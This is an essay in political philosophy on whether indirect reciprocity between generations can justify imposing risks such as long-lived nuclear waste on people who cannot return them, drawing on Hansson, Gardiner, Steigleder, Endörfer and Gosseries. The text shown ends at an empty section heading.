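# Indirect reciprocity and the fairness of risks imposed on people who cannot return them

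## The problem of people who cannot return a risk

Indirect reciprocity means giving something back to a person other than the one who gave it. For example, someone who had a generous teacher might later teach others for free. Political philosophers use the idea mostly in the theory of justice between generations, where it may explain how people could owe something to successors who will never give them anything back. The idea also matters for the ethics of risk. Many everyday risks seem fair because they are mutual. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, and all of them get to use the roads. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has built an account of fair risk on such exchanges. But some people bear risks they cannot return, and it is unclear what could make those risks fair to them.

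Suppose a country builds a group of nuclear reactors that give it cheap electricity for fifty years. The waste goes into an underground store and stays dangerous for centuries. If the store has a one in a thousand chance of leaking into the local drinking water each decade, the chance of a leak over five hundred years is about 5 percent. Only about half a percentage point of that falls within the fifty years of cheap electricity, and most of the rest falls on people born after the reactors closed. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2022) calls practices that benefit one group and burden later ones "front-loaded activities", and he counts nuclear waste, climate change and intensive agriculture among the real problems that roughly fit this pattern.

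A risk imposition is an act that raises the probability of harm to someone else. Burying the waste is a risk imposition even if the store never leaks. Many ordinary acts, such as driving, also impose risks, so a risk imposition is not necessarily wrong. The question is whether the builders could justify the risk to the people who will live with it.

### Three ways of giving back

Anna, Ben and Carla are neighbours on a river that floods. Anna lives upstream, Ben in the middle and Carla downstream. Fallen trees drift down and block the channel, so anyone who clears a stretch of the river protects only the neighbours below.

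In direct reciprocity, B repays A for what A gave B. For example, Anna protects Ben from floods by clearing her stretch of the waterway. Ben cannot protect her from floods in return, so he mends her roof, and this exchange does not involve Carla.

Indirect reciprocity can include Carla in two ways. In the downstream pattern, Ben receives protection from Anna and clears his own stretch for Carla. In the upstream pattern, Ben mends Anna's roof and, years later, Carla mends his. Between generations, philosophers call these patterns descending and ascending reciprocity. The standard example of ascending reciprocity is the pensions that today's workers pay to today's retired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that indirect reciprocity, unlike direct reciprocity, does not require the initial contributor to be among the final beneficiaries.

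Chain reciprocity is indirect reciprocity repeated along a line, so that what each person does depends on the person before or after them. Ben clears his stretch because Anna cleared hers, and Carla clears hers because Ben cleared his. If Anna stops, Ben loses his reason to continue, and Carla's house, two houses downriver from Anna's, floods as a result.

A return for a risk can take two forms. The people exposed might impose a similar danger on the risk-maker, as drivers do to each other, or they might share in the benefits of the risky practice. A person living near the waste store in the year 300 can do neither directly. She cannot bury anything under the builders' houses, and the electricity was used up long before she was born. She may still have inherited roads, medicine and knowledge that the electricity helped to pay for, and the argument from indirect reciprocity starts from these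 inherited benefits.

### Generations, cohorts and overlap

In *Justice Between Generations*, Meijers (2018) distinguishes generations as age groups, such as everyone now between 20 and 30, from generations as birth cohorts, such as everyone born between 1945 and 1955. People pass through age groups but stay in one birth cohort for life. If the young are poorer than the old, the difference may even out over whole lives, since the young will later be old. Differences between distant cohorts don't even out this way, because nobody born in the year 300 gets a turn at being one of the builders. Birth cohort is therefore the meaning that matters for long-lived risks.

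Generations overlap when some of their members are alive at the same time, as neighbouring cohorts nearly always do. People easily forget this when they speak of "future generations" as if all of them were still to come. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) uses this overlap to argue against pure time preference, which means counting welfare for less merely because it comes later. Pure time preference disadvantages young people already alive as well as the unborn. At 3 percent a year, with 25 years between parents and children, it gives the parents' lifetime welfare about twice the weight of the children's.

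Overlap also gives the young some power. A child born in the reactors' fortieth year can grow up and vote to cut the builders' pensions, which a person born in the year 300 cannot do. In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, Howarth (1992) uses overlap to argue for obligations that extend to those later people. Adults must provide for today's children, who must in turn provide for their own children, and so on indefinitely. Adults who ruin conditions for later generations therefore wrong today's children, by leaving them unable to meet that obligation and still live well themselves. Because Howarth's chain consists of duties to provide rather than returns for something received, the argument needs a further step before it counts as chain reciprocity.

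### The non-reciprocity problem

The standard form of this problem for future people owes much to John Rawls, the American philosopher who gave the first systematic account of obligations to them within a theory of justice. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt, 2015) quotes the 1971 edition of Rawls's main work: "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us." Rawls added that, since nobody can change this, the question of justice does not arise.

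The context suggests that the remark is not a dismissal of future people, although it sounds like one when read alone. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes the one-way flow of economic benefits as a natural fact. He holds that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but that institutions can be either, depending on how they deal with such facts. He saw "no insuperable difficulty" here. His solution, the just savings principle, is the rule people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to, and he thought every generation except possibly the first would gain from it.

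The British political philosopher Brian Barry explained why the one-way flow looks so damaging. David Hume, and Rawls after him, held that justice is useful only when goods are moderately scarce, people look mainly to their own interests, and no party is strong enough to ignore the rest. In a 1978 passage that Brandstedt also quotes, Barry observed that "time's arrow" guarantees that the last condition fails, because the living can affect their successors but their successors cannot affect them. A weak party may become strong among its contemporaries, but the imbalance between the builders and the people of the year 300 is permanent.

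The resulting argument has three steps:

1. People owe each other justice only if each side can benefit or harm the other.
2. Later people can neither benefit nor harm earlier people.
3. Earlier people therefore owe later people nothing as a matter of justice.

This is the non-reciprocity problem. Barry rejected step 1. If justice required rough equality of power, he argued, then the Sioux chief Red Cloud was mistaken to ask the white settlers for justice, since they had rifles and his people had bows. Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa would have been outside the scope of justice rather than unjust. These implications count heavily against the principle even when it is applied only to contemporaries.

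Step 1 also depends on what reciprocity means. Page (2007), in *Fairness on the Day after Tomorrow*, distinguishes reciprocity as mutual advantage from reciprocity as fair play. Under mutual advantage, people accept rules only for what they gain from one another's compliance, so someone who cannot affect them has nothing to bargain with. Under fair play, those who benefit from a shared practice should do their part in it. The builders of the reactors benefited from earlier people's work, so on this reading they may still have to do their part even though future people can give them nothing in return.

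### Gardiner's pure intergenerational problem

Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, restated the difficulty in terms of game theory. He imagined generations that do not overlap, each of which decides whether to overpollute. Almost every generation would prefer that they all hold back than that none does. Yet each generation, when its turn comes, prefers to overpollute whatever the others do. He called this the pure intergenerational problem.

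In a simple example, each of four generations chooses whether to build something that gives it a gain of 2 and each later generation a loss of 3.

| Generation | Gain from its own building | Cost from earlier building | Total if all build | Total if none builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −9 | −7 | 0 |

Generations 2, 3 and 4 would all be better off if nobody built. But once Generation 1 has built, Generation 2 ends at −1 if it also builds and at −3 if it refrains. Refraining leaves it 2 worse off, and the whole benefit goes to people who can give nothing back. The same holds for Generation 3, and the harm grows with each generation.

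The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated. Gardiner thinks it is worse, for two reasons. Everyone in a prisoner's dilemma wants the cooperative outcome, but here the first generation does not, because it gets 2 from universal building and 0 from universal restraint, and once it defects, its successors have no self-interested reason to comply. Generations that never coexist also lack the usual remedies available to contemporaries, who can set up penalties or rely on their other dealings with one another.

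How far this applies to real generations is debatable. The model leaves out the overlap between generations, which Gardiner says complicates the picture without resolving the basic problem. In his 2022 version, each group also cares only about what happens in its own time, which is plainly false of most parents. Still, concern for one's children and grandchildren weakens well before the year 300. More recently, in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner cited a quarter-century of weak climate policy as support for his wider analysis. That record fits his analysis, but an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between states would also predict weak policy.

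Even if the model were exact, it would explain only why self-interested generations would pass burdens on. It would not settle whether doing so is permissible. Gardiner holds that any reasonable ethical theory would forbid such buck-passing, and that a theory which permitted it should be rejected for that reason. If he is right, the pure intergenerational problem counts against any account of justice that rests on mutual advantage alone.

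### Three responses

Corvino, in *Why we need future generations*, sorts the possible replies to the non-reciprocity problem into three.

Philosophers who accept that later people cannot affect earlier ones, and that justice as reciprocity therefore does not cover later people, can respond in different ways. Some conclude that reciprocity is the wrong foundation for justice and look elsewhere for duties to the future. A utilitarian, for instance, counts the welfare of the people near the waste store whether or not they can repay anyone. Others keep reciprocity as the foundation and conclude that future people fall outside justice. On that view, the builders might have reasons of kindness to store the waste well, but nobody in the year 300 could rightly call them unjust for storing it badly.

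One can also accept the factual premise but resist the consequence, by appealing to indirect reciprocity where direct reciprocity is impossible. On the descending model, the builders owe something to their successors because they received something from their predecessors. On the ascending model, a generation gives something to the one before it and expects similar treatment from the one after. Neither model requires the people of the year 300 to give the builders anything in return.

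Corvino denies the factual premise that future people cannot reciprocate. He argues that the living already benefit from expecting later generations, because long-term investment and public borrowing depend on that expectation. If he is right, there is some direct reciprocity between the living and the unborn, and the problem does not arise in its usual form. He considers the reliance on indirect reciprocity too defensive.

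### The unborn and the distant

Like the unborn, some living people cannot affect those who endanger them, because they live too far away or are too poor. Gardiner described poor countries this way in 2006. He wrote that richer and more powerful nations were responsible for most greenhouse gas emissions, that poor nations were badly placed to hold them to account, and that the limited evidence then available suggested poor nations would suffer the worst effects. A farmer on a flood plain can protest and refuse to trade with an emitting country, but her refusal does not harm it if she sells nothing it needs.

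The farmer's weakness, unlike that of the unborn, can change. Power relations among contemporaries are relatively fluid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas remote future people will never have power over those now living. States could in principle agree on a treaty with penalties that gives the farmer's government a way to respond, but no treaty can give the people of the year 300 a vote on the reactors.

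However, reciprocity currently does little for the farmer. *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?* (Barry, 1980) divides justice as reciprocity into keeping contracts, exchanging equal value, and fair play. Barry thought all three apply between countries, since international trade is orderly enough for people to expect others to keep their side of a bargain, but he found that they require little redistribution from rich to poor. Fair play gives people grounds to criticise a state that free-rides on an existing pollution agreement, but no argument for creating an agreement where none exists, as is often the case for people exposed to a distant risk.

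Barry had a more general doubt, which applies to both groups. Reciprocity presupposes some account of who is entitled to what. A thief who steals a bicycle and sells it back to its owner at a fair price deserves no credit for the price. Similarly, a country that dumps waste beside a poor village and then pays for a clinic has given something back, but whether the exchange is fair depends partly on whether the country had any right to put the waste there.

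Risks to the unborn raise a further problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the particular people living near the store in the year 300 might never have existed without the reactors. It is therefore hard to say that the builders left any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is called the non-identity problem, and it does not arise for the farmer, who already exists.

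### The order of the questions

Anyone judging the reactors, or a similar risk, should first ask what fairness requires of people who expose others to danger. Without an answer, the judge cannot tell what is missing when the exposed people cannot respond. The judge then has to choose a model to supply the missing return, whether from what the risk-makers received, what they can expect from their successors, or something the exposed people already give them. A model that works for three neighbours on a river may fail over twenty generations, so the next question is whether the chain holds when a defector's victims cannot punish the defection. If it does, the judge has to ask how much risk it allows. Even if the builders owe their successors something, it may be unclear whether a 5 percent chance of poisoned water is too much. Finally, the judge has to check whether the case fits the model,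 given who actually received what, and from whom.

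## What a fairness justification of risk requires

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a prima facie right not to have other people put one's health or property at risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Other considerations must often outweigh it, because almost everything people do in a modern society puts somebody else at slight risk. If everyone could veto such risks, one neighbour could stop another from driving, the other could stop the first from heating with coal, and the result would be what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates". The "exemption problem" is his term for the problem of determining when others may override the right.

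Hansson, following the American philosopher Robert Nozick, doubts that a theory of rights can set a size below which risks may be ignored. Such theories treat even the theft of a penny as a violation, so they set no lower limit on harms that are certain to occur, and they contain no principle for setting a lower limit on probabilities. Hansson therefore looks at the terms on which people bear a risk.

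Hansson requires only that a risk belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He reaches this condition after considering simpler ones. If a risk were acceptable whenever it brought someone a greater benefit, one person could endanger another for profit. If the person at risk had to gain from that very risk, almost nothing would be acceptable, since nobody gains from a stranger's car journey. Reciprocity avoids both problems, because people can accept a risk from others in return for permission to create the same one. But people seldom exchange identical risks, so Hansson's condition also allows exchanges of different ones. In his example, one person lives beside a factory whose product she never uses, and uses the product of a distant second factory. A neighbour of the second factory uses only the first factory's product, so each bears a risk for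 the other's benefit.

Requiring only that a system of risk-taking benefit the person exposed is still too weak. Hansson imagines a labour force in which an upper class lives safely while a lower class does the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The lower class benefits, but hardly anyone would call the system fair. His final criterion therefore adds justice to the requirement of benefit. Others may expose a person to a risk only within a system of risk-taking that benefits her and gives her a fair share of the advantages. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary and does not say how to measure a fair share. He also holds that meeting it overrides the right not to be exposed to risk without cancelling it, so others may still have duties to the person at risk.

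In his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson added the condition that each exposed person should have as much influence over decisions about the exposure as every similarly exposed person could have without losing the benefits that justify it. This gives people in the same position an equal say, but not a veto. The condition matters a good deal for the farmer on the flood plain, whose government could take part in a treaty negotiation. It does much less for the people living near the waste store in the year 300. None of them can influence the builders, so each already has as much influence as all of them could have. The builders therefore satisfy the condition, read literally, without doing anything.

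### Why benefits to other people do not count

Standard risk analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity, adds up the results for everybody, and accepts the risk if the total benefits are larger. Hansson's main objection is that this ignores how benefits and risks are distributed. A polluting plant's economic benefits to Sweden may outweigh the harm to health, while the people next door bear all of the health risk and receive only a small part of the money. They can reasonably ask how they benefit from the plant, which the national total does not show.

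The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a sharper example, a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and 1 for the second, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must endanger the single person. Many people would rather spread the risk, and it seems odd to call them irrational. Hansson's own version is less persuasive. A repairman can stop a gas leak at a 90 percent risk to his life, or the factory can release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. Sparing the repairman then adds about nine expected deaths. Hansson claims only that a rational person may spare him, and the case against summing does not depend on this example.

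On Hansson's view, villagers in the year 300 need not accept the reactors' total benefit as a reason for exposing them to risk, even if fifty years of cheap electricity for millions of people is worth far more than the expected harm to their village. The electricity counts in their case only to the extent that some of its benefits reached them.

### Three meanings of "reciprocal"

People may call a risk reciprocal because everyone bears an equal risk, because people impose different risks on one another, or because everyone benefits from the practice that creates it.

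A dyer and a metalworker have workshops side by side. The dyer's fumes give the metalworker a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal lung disease, and the metalworker's furnace gives the dyer the same yearly chance of dying in a fire. Over fifty years, that comes to about 1 in 2,000 for each. Both earn a good living from trades they could not practise if they had to keep each other perfectly safe. Their workshops also drain into a stream. A child who drinks from it downstream has a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of fatal poisoning, but buys nothing from the workshops and receives nothing from them.

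The child's exposure fails Hansson's criterion because the system of risk-taking does not work to her advantage. All three people bear a risk of the same size, but that is not enough to make her exposure fair, since the owners earn an income in return for their risk and she gains nothing. The fact that she endangers neither owner does not by itself make her exposure unfair. A bedridden neighbour who endangers nobody might still gain from the workshops, through cheap goods or local taxes, and the criterion could then permit the neighbour's exposure. Reducing the child's risk to one in a million would make her safer, but she would still gain nothing from the system.

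Suppose the owners now pay for a clinic that lowers the child's yearly risk of dying from other causes by 3 in 100,000. She is safer on balance by 2 in 100,000, so the system works to her advantage. But it may still not be equitable. For instance, if filtering their waste would cost the owners a week's profit, she could argue that they are keeping too much of the gain for themselves.

Like the child, the people of the year 300 cannot expose the builders to any risk, so a share in the benefits is the only kind of reciprocity that could count under Hansson's criterion. But it is less clear what "advantage" means for them. We can ask how the child would have fared without the workshops, but many people of the year 300 would not have existed without the reactors, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem. If we compare their lives with never having lived, almost any tolerable life passes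 the test, however dangerous the water. The requirement of a fair share is more useful, since we can ask whether people received a fair share of what the reactors produced without comparing their lives to non-existence. Applying it would still require working out what a fair share is among people who live centuries apart.

### Systemic risk

The two owners are easy to identify, but many modern risks can't be traced to particular people in this way. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, came from isolated acts such as assaults, while the courts of his time dealt mainly with railroads and factories. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, used this remark to introduce Aaron James's article *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017). *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) describes systemic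 risks as the product of many interconnected actions, none of them wrongful and each a negligible cause of the danger. By its account, James holds that fairness requires people to take the reasonably available precautions that give each person who bears the risk a favourable ratio of expected benefits to risks.

James, like Hansson, judges the risk from each person's position. Allowing ambulances to ignore traffic rules puts everyone at slightly greater risk, but James finds this acceptable because each person stands a good chance of needing one. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, replies that total harms and benefits plausibly matter too, since people would surely reconsider this permission if ambulances killed more people than they saved. That seems right, but while it gives a reason to end a practice that does more harm than good, it does not show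 that doing more good than harm is enough to justify a practice.

James's emphasis on precaution is a useful addition, because it means the builders could not defend a shallow waste store by pointing to what later people inherited if they could have afforded a deeper one. But unless precaution eliminates the risk, it cannot satisfy the condition for someone whose expected benefit is zero, because the ratio of benefit to risk stays at zero however small the risk becomes. A filter would therefore have to be perfect to satisfy the condition for the child.

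### Steigleder's account of rights

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) doubts that reciprocity can justify imposing risks. If the exchange is of identical risks on the road, it leaves out pedestrians who never drive. If the risks differ, it is hard to show that all the risks people impose on one another amount to the same potential for harm. This second objection is less damaging to Hansson's final criterion, which requires a fair share of advantages rather than equal harm. But it is hardly easier to verify that a whole system of risks leaves a given person better off.

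Steigleder begins with two rights. People have a right that others not expose them to relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to act in ways that create risks. He then divides risks according to which right a general rule would restrict more. People may generally impose F-risks, or risks to freedom, because banning them would restrict people too much. These include drinking coffee over a borrowed book that one can replace, and serious dangers that a careful person can keep under control. People generally may not impose W-risks, or risks to well-being, which include uncontrolled risks of serious harm, harms that nobody can fully make good, and potential catastrophes. The waste store is a W-risk because its builders, however careful, cannot control a leak that occurs after their deaths.

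Steigleder allows three kinds of justification for a W-risk. The first is informed and voluntary consent from the people affected, which people not yet born cannot give. The second applies in an emergency, when a more important right may take priority over a less important one, but it cannot justify a permanent practice. The third, which he calls normative inevitability, allows a risky practice to continue if people need it to prevent greater risks and if it leaves each affected person's own rights better protected. Society must also insure those who are harmed, and those who gain more must contribute more. Steigleder rules out exposing one group merely to reduce other people's risks or to increase their opportunities.

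The risk to the child downstream fails this test as clearly as it fails Hansson's. For later generations, Steigleder's test is stricter in one respect, because it counts the protection of rights, where Hansson's counts advantages in general. Cheap electricity that only made people in the year 300 somewhat richer would be an advantage but perhaps not a justification, though it might be both if it paid for the water systems and hospitals that keep them alive. The insurance requirement is harder to meet, because the society that must pay for a leak in the year 300 may have no connection with the one that built the reactors, except that it inherited the waste.

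### Compensation when some people gain and others bear the risk

When one group benefits from a risk and another bears it, compensation might replace the benefit that the second group doesn't receive. Endörfer examines such cases within contractualism, Thomas Scanlon's moral theory, which holds that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' reasons for rejecting a principle count, so a million people's small conveniences cannot add up to outweigh one person's death.

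Jeb, an Amish farmer, lives under a flight path and never flies. A piece of falling debris costs him an arm. Ten million people are in his position, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million, so about ten of them will probably be injured this way. Ex ante contractualists judge air travel by each person's prospects before anyone gets hurt. They permit it because they regard a one in a million risk as a smaller burden than having to give up flying. Ex post contractualists consider the burden on whoever will end up injured, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. They don't discount the loss of an arm for its low probability, so they would forbid air travel without compensation.

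Endörfer then compares two compensation schemes. One gives $500,000, which he assumes would make up for the loss, to each person hit by debris. The other gives 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more to the injured. Before any debris falls, each scheme is worth 50 cents to a person at risk, and each would cost about $5 million. Somebody who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the first, and would choose the second if it paid a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that his 50 cents was all he was owed. Endörfer concludes that ex ante contractualism cannot explain what people like Jeb are owed.

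Ex ante contractualists could answer that everyone has a general duty to help the injured. Endörfer replies that if the help is worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If the help ends at the emergency room, the ex ante view is still callous. Another answer is that cautious people would prefer insurance to a flat payment. Endörfer thinks a large enough flat payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. The scheme would then cost $100 billion, or $500 for each of 200 million passengers, which is not a trivial burden. The people paying might have grounds to reject it, but those grounds would concern their own expense and would not explain the callousness towards Jeb.

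Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is demanding. Money cannot compensate someone for death, so if debris were likely to kill someone, he would forbid the flights unless a ban caused comparable harm. He suggests that planes should perhaps not fly over homes.

The objection applies to the argument from inheritance. The builders and the people of the year 300 are separate groups, and the roads, medicine and knowledge that the builders leave behind go to everyone, whether or not the store leaks. The inheritance resembles the flat payment in this way, although it is worth much more. A family with a poisoned well could agree that it had inherited a great deal and still ask why nobody had provided for a leak. To answer them, the builders would have had to leave a dedicated fund and institutions able to maintain it for centuries, and even then the fund could not make up for a death. Hansson's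 criterion does not settle this, because he does not say whether a system must work to a person's advantage only before the harm occurs or also afterwards.

### A duty to give and a permission to endanger

Even a very large inheritance might not justify the waste, because a duty to give people a benefit does not include permission to endanger them. Philosophers who appeal to reciprocity between generations ask what one generation must give another, while Hansson, James and Steigleder all ask when one person may expose another to danger.

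The neighbours on the river show why. Suppose Anna's work gave Ben flood protection worth 10 units, and Ben therefore owes Carla the same. He clears his stretch, which gives Carla her 10 units. He also keeps drums of fuel on the bank for his own use, and they might leak into her well. A leak is unlikely but would cause a large loss, so Carla's expected loss is 1 unit. When she complains and Ben points to the cleared channel, she can answer that he already owed her that work, so doing it gave him no right to put her well at risk.

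Ben might say that he owes Carla a net benefit, not any particular benefit. Then he has given her only 9 units and still owes her 1. But suppose the fuel also runs a pump that gives Carla 3 more units of protection, and Ben could not run the pump without it. She then receives a net benefit of 12, and Ben can point to a benefit that he did not already owe her and that depends on the danger. This comes close to the kind of system Hansson has in mind.

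The argument from indirect reciprocity therefore needs a further premise if it is to justify risks. The premise could be that people may pass on a danger if the practice that creates it also gives each person exposed a fair share of benefits beyond what that person was already owed, and if these benefits outweigh the danger to that person. Without the words "beyond what that person was already owed", Ben could use the same benefit both to settle his debt and to excuse the drums. The benefits must also come from the dangerous practice, because if Ben could run the pump on something safer, Carla would gain nothing from the drums. And they must reach each person exposed. A generation might gain overall from the reactors while the village near the store loses, and offsetting the village's loss against the generation's gain would bring back the summing that Hansson rejects.

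Some people who accept a duty to give will reject this premise. If Anna left Ben a clean river, Carla may say that he owes her a clean river, and that no pump can replace it. On that view, reciprocity limits risks but never permits them, because if Ben passes on the danger, he fails to pass on what he received. A fairness theory of risk also cannot settle how much Ben owes. If he stored no fuel, Hansson's criterion would give him no reason to clear the channel. How much of an inheritance can count in favour of a risk depends on how much of it the earlier generation owed anyway.

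## Owing the next generation because the last one gave

Descending reciprocity offers an account of what one generation owes the next, apart from any question of risk. In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, the philosopher Axel Gosseries (2008) splits the model into two maxims. Under the justificatory maxim, a generation owes something to the next because it received something from its predecessors. Under the substantive maxim, it owes at least as much as it inherited.

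To measure the amount owed, Gosseries counts everything of value that one generation passes to the next, including machines, buildings, knowledge, institutions, culture and the natural environment. He considers only the total, not what makes it up, so he doesn't ask whether new technology can replace oil that people have burned.

*The Egalitarian case* (Gosseries, 2005) gives a family example, in which parents pay for their children's university studies "in return" for what the grandparents once paid for theirs. Similarly, suppose Generation 1 leaves a basket worth 100. Generation 2 may live off it but must leave at least 100 to Generation 3. If it fells a forest worth 10, it has to add something else worth 10, perhaps a railway. If it chooses to leave 110, Generation 3 then owes 110 to Generation 4, because under the maxim each generation owes at least as much as it received. Generosity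 therefore raises the debt of people who never asked for it, and a generation that receives less owes less.

Under the descending model, a generation may enlarge the basket but is only required not to shrink it. Gosseries points out that utilitarianism demands more, because invested capital grows and early generations can increase total welfare by consuming less. He also compares theories of justice between generations to the notices in unstaffed mountain huts. The descending model corresponds to "Leave the hut as clean as you found it." The rule "Leave it as clean as you would have liked to find it" requires more of a guest who arrives after a careless party.

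### Why receiving might create a duty

Brian Barry objected to the justificatory maxim with an example. If a stranger offers someone a toffee apple, and she eats and enjoys it, she does not seem to acquire even a small duty to give toffee apples to other people. The stranger attached no conditions, and she did not ask for the toffee apple, just as people do not ask for their inheritance.

Gosseries replies that a generation which takes and does not pass on is a free rider, like a train passenger without a ticket, because it benefits from earlier generations' sacrifices and makes none of its own. Suppose that keeping the basket in repair takes each generation 10 units of effort, and that an intact basket gives its heirs 30 units of benefit. A generation that inherits an intact basket and repairs it gains 20 units overall, while one that lets it decay gains 30 and leaves the next generation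 nothing. The generation that lets it decay is 10 units better off because it skipped the repairs its predecessors made. If they had skipped them too, it would have inherited no benefit.

On this reading, the toffee apple is a poor comparison, since the stranger gave up very little and there was no practice of passing toffee apples along. A better comparison would be a street where each household makes toffee apples for the next house every autumn, but one household eats its apples for years and never makes any. The neighbours could reasonably complain, even though that household never asked for the apples.

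One objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the street. He denied that a resident who has enjoyed listening must give up a day when her turn comes. If he is right, receiving an unrequested benefit creates no duty, however much work went into it. A defender of the descending model can answer that the duty comes from how people treat the benefits later, not from receiving them. Nobody chooses to be born into a country with drains and schools, but adults do choose whether to repair the drains or spend the money on themselves. A generation that lets the drains collapse uses up what other people built, whereas Nozick's resident only declines to add a day of her own. That difference seems large enough to save the free-rider reading for at least part of the inheritance.

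The train comparison gives less support to the substantive maxim, which requires each generation to leave at least as much as it inherited. A ticket covers the passenger's share of the cost of running the railway, which may be far below what the journey is worth to her. By analogy, a generation would owe its share of the sacrifice, 10 units of effort, whatever size of basket resulted. If a long drought doubled the effort needed for repairs, 10 units would leave a smaller basket, but the generation would still have done its share. The substantive maxim would require it to work twice as hard. Someone could therefore accept the free-rider reading and reject the substantive maxim.

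### Why the return goes forward

Even if receiving creates a debt, it is not obvious why the living should owe it to their successors. Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, treats this as a separate objection from the question of why anyone must give back at all.

Corvino gives the example of a host who invites a guest to lunch, reasonably expecting a return invitation, but has to flee the city for good a few days later. The guest can no longer repay the host, but this does not mean that he owes lunch to a random third person. Similarly, when the people who provided for later generations die, the debt to them may lapse.

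Whether a debt lapses when the giver can no longer be repaid plausibly depends on what the giver was trying to do. If a host fed a guest as part of a friendly exchange between the two of them, the guest would not continue it by feeding a stranger. But if the founder of a scholarship asks each graduate to support a later student, the graduates still owe that support after the founder dies. If earlier generations saw their work as part of something that was meant to go on, then giving to successors continues what they began. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, attribute a view of this kind to the philosopher Anja Karnein, on which earlier and later generations belong to one cooperative project that extends over time and contribute to shared goals.

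This makes it natural for the obligation to run forward, but only for things that belong to such a project. A constitution or a body of scientific knowledge fits the description well, but the basket also includes coal seams and shopping centres, which do not.

### Debts to the dead

If the living must give to their successors because earlier people wanted them to, they seem to owe the debt to those earlier people. Gosseries regards this as a serious obstacle. Anyone who does not separate the duty to the next generation from a duty to the original benefactors must accept duties to the dead. Gosseries argues that such duties make sense only if the dead exist in some morally relevant way, which many people do not believe. A liberal state is supposed to remain neutral between its citizens' metaphysical beliefs and their ideas of a good life, so it would have trouble justifying a tax for a waste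 fund by appealing to what taxpayers owe the dead.

Some philosophers accept duties to the dead. Annette Baier imagined a generation that makes sacrifices to found first-rate universities for everyone who comes after, and a second generation that lets them deteriorate. She held that the second generation wrongs its predecessors as well as its successors. Janna Thompson (2020), in *The Ethics of Intergenerational Relationships*, largely agrees, but thinks it depends on how the second generation spent the money instead. It is hard to say that it did anything wrong if it gave children better primary and secondary schools, but Baier's verdict is much more plausible if it paid for short-lived public entertainments.

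Thompson's distinction suggests that the dead are owed at most respect for their general purpose, and that later people may depart from the particular plan. This fits with measuring the basket by its size, but it is unclear what such respect does for the dead. In *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, Cormack (2019) also defends indirect reciprocity, and notes that the living can honour or blacken earlier people's reputations and continue or abandon their projects, but cannot affect how well their lives went for them while they were alive. Someone who thinks only experiences can make a life better or worse will see nothing here that the living could owe the dead.

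The other possibility is to separate the two duties. The living would then owe the debt to the next generation alone, and the predecessors' sacrifice would explain why the debt exists. The train comparison supports this up to a point. A fare dodger wrongs the other passengers, who have to pay more, even if the founders of the railway died a century ago. The state could then avoid metaphysics and tell its citizens not to take the benefits of a practice without sharing its burdens.

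Passengers can complain about a fare dodger because they bought tickets, but the next generation has not yet contributed anything. A defender of the justificatory maxim, which holds that we owe the next generation because the last one gave to us, must therefore explain why free-riding on the dead wrongs the unborn in particular. The obvious explanations are that later people will need what the living could pass on, or that they matter as much as anyone else. Either is a good reason to leave them something, but would be just as good if the living had received nothing. This is probably the most serious problem for the maxim, because directing the duty to the next generation instead of the dead threatens to make the past irrelevant.

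### Goods that merely outlasted their makers

The free-rider reading also requires that earlier people made sacrifices, but much of what they left behind involved none. Thompson gives the example of people who pile up wealth out of greed and leave it behind only because they die. A gift in the ordinary sense is something one person intentionally gives another, and Thompson argues that merely acquiring what others could not take with them does not require any particular response.

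The point affects how much a generation owes. Suppose a generation inherits a basket worth 100, of which earlier people built or preserved 40 for the sake of those who would come later, while the other 60 outlasted its makers. If only gifts create debts, the generation may use up 60 without free-riding on anyone. The substantive maxim, which requires it to leave 100, would then require 60 more than it owes.

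The figure may be higher than 40. Thompson observes that people commonly care about the heritage they leave, and that even Silicon Valley tycoons who fund research into longer lives suppose it will benefit humankind. Motives are also often mixed. A town may build a bridge mainly for its own use but pay extra for stone that will last two centuries, and that extra cost is a gift. Restraint can also count as a gift, as when landowners who could have sold their whole forest leave half standing for their grandchildren.

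Still, these considerations do not raise the figure to 100, and nobody could sort the motives of millions of dead people well enough to calculate it. A defender might therefore drop the appeal to intentions and hold that any benefit creates a debt, no matter who produced it or why. But the toffee apple was a real gift, and even that seemed too weak to obligate anyone. A benefit that nobody intended and that required no extra sacrifice seems an even weaker basis for a debt.

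### The first generation and every later inventor

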